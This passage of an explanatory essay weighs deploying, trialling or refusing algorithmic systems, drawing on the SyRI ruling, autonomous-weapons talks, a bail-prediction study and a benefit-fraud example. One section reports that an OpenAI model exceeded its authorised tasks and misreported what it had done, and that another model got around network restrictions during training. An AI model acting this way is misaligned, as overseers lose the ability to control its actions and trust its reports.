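The weak point is how much the detective has to know before she sees the score. If an anonymous caller says that a man was near the house, and a profile then rates him as dangerous, she has a fact, but her suspicion rests mostly on the profile. A court would have to establish what she believed before she saw the score. A police force could also add one or two facts to a profile and argue that it no longer relies "solely" on profiling. The Act classes crime-risk systems that don't rely solely on profiling as high-risk, which means they are allowed under conditions instead of banned.

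### A court refuses: SyRI

On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI, a Dutch system that searched linked government databases for possible fraud, violated the right to private life. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but objected that the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, so nobody could check how SyRI worked or rule out discrimination. Discrimination was a serious concern because the authorities had used SyRI only in deprived neighbourhoods.

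Officials investigated the people SyRI flagged before taking action against them, but the court still found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person's private life. Later human review did not make up for the fact that nobody outside the government could examine the system.

The government lost largely because it hadn't shown that such a serious intrusion was justified. The court didn't decide that SyRI was inaccurate or that linking data to find fraud is always wrong, so the ruling doesn't fit neatly under any of the four grounds. The government didn't appeal, but the court had left room for a better law, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing act that critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI".

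### Governments try to agree: autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, but they have not agreed on a treaty. A group of government experts has a mandate to draft the elements of a possible agreement in time for a review conference in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In November 2025, more than 150 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging progress, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

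The group's drafts would prohibit weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and would require appropriate human judgement and control over the others. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to go further. Since 2021, it has recommended that countries ban autonomous weapons that are designed to target people or whose effects people can't sufficiently predict.

These two proposals have different justifications. A ban on unpredictable weapons is meant to keep weapons under human control, and better engineering might one day make it unnecessary. A ban on targeting people rests mainly on the belief that a machine should not decide to kill someone, however well it tells soldiers from civilians. The United States has argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. If so, that is a strong reply to the worry about errors, but it doesn't address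 the moral objection.

### A company refuses: GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model for long tasks with little human help that it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar".

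Both faults make an agent harder to oversee. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model was less "lazy" when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Persistence may have made the model more useful but also harder to control.

Mint also describes an incident on 20 September in which a different OpenAI model got around network restrictions during training and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about two and a half more hours to stop the run.

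The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a postponement as much as a refusal. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a news report in Russian, says that OpenAI expects to train the model's base further and build new GPT-6 models from it. The case shows that a company can hold back a product for safety reasons shortly before its planned release. But OpenAI set the bar, ran the tests and can change its mind, so the decision is weak evidence of what a company would do under more commercial pressure. The reasons for refusal can also change quickly. In 2022 Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature", but four years later OpenAI withheld a model partly because the model had exceeded its authority.

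### The case against refusing

An agency that refuses a system usually keeps a human process, which may be worse. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied bail decisions in New York City, where judges were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict that risk. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed court, so they took the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had the algorithm choose more people to jail from that group, and compared the results with those of stricter judges.

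In simulations, the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. It could also reduce the share of Black and Hispanic people among those in jail. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1 per cent. A model that imitated the judges' usual decisions also did better than the judges, which suggests that some of the variation in their decisions was noise. Refusing to use the algorithm could therefore keep people in jail who would have come to court.

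Written rules have faults too. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that officials often choose criteria for benefits by intuition, with vague goals, and never test whether the rules achieve those goals. Patients can also die if a hospital rejects a system that would have found more cancers.

Bans may also become outdated. EU lawmakers had to add two within two years of the AI Act's entry into force because image generators had spread so quickly. A ban that is no longer needed is harder to notice than one that is missing, because nobody can collect evidence from a system that nobody may use. The AI Act exempts most research done before a system is sold, but not tests in real-world conditions, as the text from Osborne Clarke shows. A laboratory can therefore study whether software identifies emotions correctly, but a company can't try it on its staff to see whether the ban still makes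 sense. Supporters of limited trials argue that an agency would learn more by using a system on a few hundred closely monitored cases than by debating it in advance.

This is a strong case, especially against refusing a system only because it makes mistakes. But the bail result is weaker than it looks, because it comes from a simulation in which the algorithm made the decisions. When real judges in Kentucky and Wisconsin saw risk scores, little or nothing improved. If the gain depends on people following the algorithm, it supports automating the decision rather than adding an algorithm to a judge's work.

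Trials are a good way to find out whether a system works, but they can't settle whether using it is wrong. A trial of the protest cameras would show only that the police can identify protesters. Trials also need participants, and someone who depends on sickness benefit can't easily refuse to take part. An agency can reduce this problem by first having the system score real claims without anyone seeing or acting on the scores.

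Bans on systems that don't work, or that nobody can oversee, should have a review date, because new evidence could remove the reason for them. A ban on a use that is wrong in itself doesn't need to expire when the technology improves. Lawmakers could keep bans up to date more easily if they stated which kind of reason they had for each one.

### Who should carry the burden of proof?

The burden of proof decides what happens when the evidence is unclear. Suppose the benefits office tests its system on 950 honest claimants while caseworkers screen another 950 without it. The system wrongly flags 80 people and the caseworkers wrongly flag 90, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. The city can use the system if critics have to prove that it is harmful, but not if the city has to prove that it is better than the caseworkers alone.

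Wang and colleagues want developers and the organisations that use their systems to bear the burden of justifying them. They provide 27 questions to answer before deployment, and say that developers without satisfactory answers should not be allowed to proceed. Their reasoning is partly moral, since they think anyone who exercises power over others should have to justify it. It is also practical, because a claimant has neither the company's code nor the city's records, and may not even know that a score exists.

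Putting the burden of proof on developers could, like Green's proposal, protect an old process that nobody has tested. The city should therefore have to show that the system does better than the present process on measures chosen in advance, and publish the results for both. If the caseworkers are careless or biased, the city shouldn't treat rejecting the software as approval of their work.

The justification required should also depend on what is at stake. Wang and colleagues would demand more from governments than from private firms, and more when people have little choice, when the consequences are severe, or when the decision imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity. A benefits office would need strong justification on all four criteria, whereas a travel agency that predicts who might want a holiday would need little.

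Elected lawmakers have to decide whether a use is wrong in itself, because evidence of this kind can't settle it. Courts have to protect people's rights if lawmakers decide badly.

### The benefit-fraud system on the four grounds

The benefits office can apply each ground to its own system. The facts below would point towards different decisions:

| Question | Deploy | Limited trial | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
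| Is the use acceptable if the system is accurate? | It compares claims with relevant records, and claimants know about it | A trial can't settle this | It searches claimants' private messages or shopping habits |
| Does it work? | On new claims, it finds more fraud and flags fewer honest people than caseworkers do | It has done well only on old claims | It does no better than chance, or the company won't allow tests |
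| Is it judging the claim or someone's future? | It estimates whether this claim is false, and an investigator can check | It combines facts about the claim with facts about the person | It penalises people for fraud they might commit later |
| Can people oversee it? | Caseworkers have enough time, and tests show that they catch its errors | They have the time and authority, but nobody has tested them | Payments stop before anyone reads the file, and the city won't change this |

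The city should deploy the system only if every question has a good answer. One serious failure is enough reason to refuse, because finding more fraud doesn't justify reading people's private messages. The system could also be illegal. If it used a claimant's behaviour in an unrelated part of life, it might count as social scoring. If it predicted criminal fraud solely from nationality, neighbourhood and family size, it could fall under the ban on predicting crime, even if a caseworker reviewed every score.

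Suppose none of this applies. The system compares what claimants say with employment and address records, and the city keeps paying existing claimants during an investigation. Of the 120 claims the system flags in a month, 40 are fraudulent. A random selection of 120 claims would contain about six frauds, so the system does much better than chance. But caseworkers may too. If they would find 30 frauds among 120 claims they chose themselves, using the system would mean ten more frauds found and ten fewer wrongful investigations each month.

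The company's figures come from old claims, so the city should start with a limited trial. It could randomly assign half of each month's claims to the system and half to caseworkers alone, and each method would flag about 60 claims a month. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between one fraud in three flagged claims and one in four, the city would need about 460 flagged claims from each method, or about eight months of claims. During the trial, it should also test its caseworkers on planted errors, and it should stop early if honest claimants begin to lose money they need for rent or food. The burden of proof is on the city, so it should stop using the system if the trial ends without clear evidence that the system does better.
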